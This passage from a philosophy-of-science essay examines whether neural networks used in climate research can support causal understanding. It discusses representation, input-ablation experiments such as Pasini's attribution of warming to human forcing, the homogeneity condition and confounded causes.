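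They also argue that the link and the model's workings are not separate topics. A network may predict well by relying on a misleading correlation, as the pneumonia models did with asthma, and we can find this out only by learning which features it uses. Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, similarly argue that if a small change in the input greatly changes a climate model's output, scientists need to know whether the climate is that sensitive or only the model. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and assess it by five criteria, including how well a model represents physical processes and whether its users know where it stops being valid.

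Sullivan is right that transparency is not enough, since two fully readable models in the seven-variable simulation gave conflicting results for X₃ and X₅. But her example of Schelling's model shows why opacity matters. Researchers could look for evidence about that model because it contains a definite hypothesis about what people prefer. We can't collect evidence linking a network to a phenomenon if we don't know what the network implies about the phenomenon's causes. Identifying a component and its role can supply a hypothesis about those causes.

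### Do networks represent their targets?

A component presumably has to represent something in the atmosphere to tell us about it. Phillip Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), distinguishes two views of what this requires. On substantive views, a relation such as similarity must hold between the model and its target, and the model's users must specify which part stands for what. On deflationary views, a model represents its target if scientists have an accepted way to justify inferences from the model to the target.

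Users of a general-purpose network typically draw conclusions about the world from its output without interpreting any of its parts. Kieval concludes that such networks do not represent their targets on substantive views of representation. Deflationary views could count them as representations, but only by counting almost any inference from one thing to another as representation, which would make the idea nearly empty. Sullivan argues that networks represent in the same way as highly idealised toy models. Kieval replies that people who use toy models do interpret the parts. In Schelling's model, for instance, an empty square stands for a vacant house.

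Researchers could assign meanings after training by using decoders or intervening on a network's activity. Kieval thinks these methods have the wrong target because they mainly explain what the network does. Even if a network uses information about a real feature, people may not be able to draw conclusions about the world from it. This fits the distinction between auditing a network and using it for scientific inference, but an audit can still suggest a claim about the world and show which part of the network the claim came from.

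Kieval proposes that scientists can characterise the target indirectly, by designing the network to fit what they know. The design of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, favours distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two amino acids can't exceed the distance by way of a third. Kieval argues that a design like this gives scientists some reason to think the network has learned real structure, even when they can't interpret what it has learned.

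That reason can be weak. In the convection experiments, a penalty improved accuracy in the warmer climate more than built-in conservation laws did. Also, although a suitable design supports trust in the network as a whole, we can't infer from it what any particular hidden component represents.

### Switching off human influence on the climate

Researchers can also learn about causes by switching off an input, which usually has a known meaning. Beisbart describes an example from Knüsel and Baumberger (*Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, 2020). Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learned to predict global temperature from forcings, influences on the Earth's energy balance such as greenhouse gases and changes in the Sun. They ran it with and without human-caused forcing, and only the run that included it reproduced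 the observed warming.

The inference from these runs uses John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases differ in only one factor, and the effect occurs only where that factor is present, the factor is at least part of the cause. According to Beisbart, the inference holds only if the model correctly captures how temperature depends on the forcings and the comparison satisfies the homogeneity condition, which means that changing the input does not change any other cause of the effect.

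In *Attribution of recent temperature behaviour reassessed by a neural-network method*, Pasini, Racca and colleagues (2017) used small neural networks to study the causes of recent temperature changes. Each network had three inputs (human, solar and volcanic forcing) and four hidden neurons. Together the networks reproduced about 83 per cent of the variation in annual temperature since 1850. When the team held human forcing at its 1850 value, the recent warming disappeared from the networks' output.

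Pasini's team did not retrain the networks for this test. Earlier studies had trained separate networks on human and natural forcings and compared how well each fitted the temperature record. The team considers this comparison unreliable because networks fit data so easily. The 1850 value is also a more natural reference than hidden neurons usually have, because it describes a real state of the world. But the altered inputs combine the human forcing of 1850 with the solar forcing of recent decades. The training data probably never included that combination, so the network's output relies on extrapolation.

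The homogeneity condition is plausible here because human emissions don't change the Sun or cause volcanic eruptions. We know this from physics, not from the network. The forcing data also depend on physics, since scientists calculate the forcing from greenhouse gases with standard formulas. The result therefore depends more on physical theory than a result from a network trained on raw measurements would, although it doesn't rely on the climate models' simulations of the atmosphere.

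### Correlated and missing causes

The condition is much less secure for the pause in warming between 1945 and 1975. Pasini and colleagues could explain the pause mostly by sulphates, polluting particles that cool the climate, when they used their main forcing data. When they used two other estimates of human forcing, in which sulphates cool less, the networks relied instead on the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation, a slow variation in North Atlantic temperature. They drew no final conclusion about which mattered more.

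They also found evidence that sulphates may drive the oscillation. Networks trained to predict the oscillation no longer reproduced its characteristic shape when sulphate forcing was held constant. If sulphates do drive it, reducing them would also change the oscillation, so switching off only the sulphate input does not show what would happen if sulphates were reduced.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose S and A are both 0 in early records and both 1 in later ones, while an outcome T rises from 0 to 5. At least three accounts fit the records:

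| How the world works | Real effect on T of removing S |
|---|---|
| T = 2S + 3A, and S causes A | Falls by 5 |
| T = 2S + 3A, and S and A rose together by chance | Falls by 2 |
| An unrecorded cause produces S, A and T | No change |

A network might learn 2S + 3A, 5S or 5A, since all of them fit perfectly. Switching off S then lowers its output by 2, 5 or 0, depending on which formula training happened to find. We can't tell from the records which row of the table is true. Concurvity creates the same ambiguity for additive curves. Even if the network learned the correct formula, 2S + 3A, switching off S alone would give the wrong answer in the first row, because removing S in the world would also remove A.

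Simulations avoid part of this problem because researchers control them. *Modeling suggests fossil fuel emissions have been driving increased land carbon uptake since the turn of the 20th Century* estimates the effect of carbon dioxide on plant growth by subtracting a simulation with constant carbon dioxide levels from an otherwise identical one in which they change. The homogeneity condition then holds by design, but the result describes the real world only if the simulation is fit for that purpose. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) raises this concern about climate models and notes that some attribution methods also assume that effects add up. If carbon dioxide and rainfall interact, the effect of carbon dioxide depends on how rainfall varies in both runs.

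Researchers can also remove a cause from the simulations used to train a network. In *Detecting climate signals using explainable AI*, networks learned to estimate the year from climate maps. Their estimates for real maps tracked the actual year more closely after training on simulations that held industrial aerosols at 1920 levels, even though real aerosol levels changed. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the right causes.

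### What the two kinds of removal support

Researchers can turn the result of an ablation into a claim about the world only if they know what the component represents and have evidence that its counterpart has a similar effect in the target system. If they switch off an input instead, they already know what it represents, because people chose and measured that quantity. This approach still requires homogeneity and a network that remains accurate for the altered input.

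A network therefore does not have to be modular for us to find a cause with it. Nobody had to know what the four hidden neurons in Pasini's networks did, or whether they worked separately. But the experiment identified only a partial cause. It did not describe how greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation and so warm the surface, which we know from physics.

A full explanation may need separable relationships, as Hausman and Woodward's condition suggests, but the explanation can separate them even if the network does not. The gravity network that mixed distance with velocity still captured the correct dynamics, and physicists could state those dynamics with distance and velocity as separate quantities.

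Modularity is also not sufficient. The asthma term in the pneumonia model is perfectly separable, but a doctor who deletes it does not learn what asthma does to an untreated patient.

Modularity helps most with Beisbart's ability condition. If components act independently and have known meanings, a scientist can work out the effect of changing one without rerunning the network, much as we can predict the effect of greasing a slope. This is also close to de Regt's test of intelligibility.

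A separable component can also help with justification, but only indirectly, by giving scientists something specific to test. Knüsel argues in the thesis *Epistemological Issues in Data-Driven Modeling in Climate Research* (2020) that models built from data can help us understand a phenomenon when we have enough background knowledge to judge whether they represent it accurately. Scientists can check this by varying the inputs and comparing the model's responses with what they already know. The same approach could work for internal components. To follow up Gu and Last's finding about convection in GraphCast, meteorologists could weaken convection in a physics-based simulation of the same storms, see whether the storms also deepen less in the simulation, and compare both results with observations of real storms.
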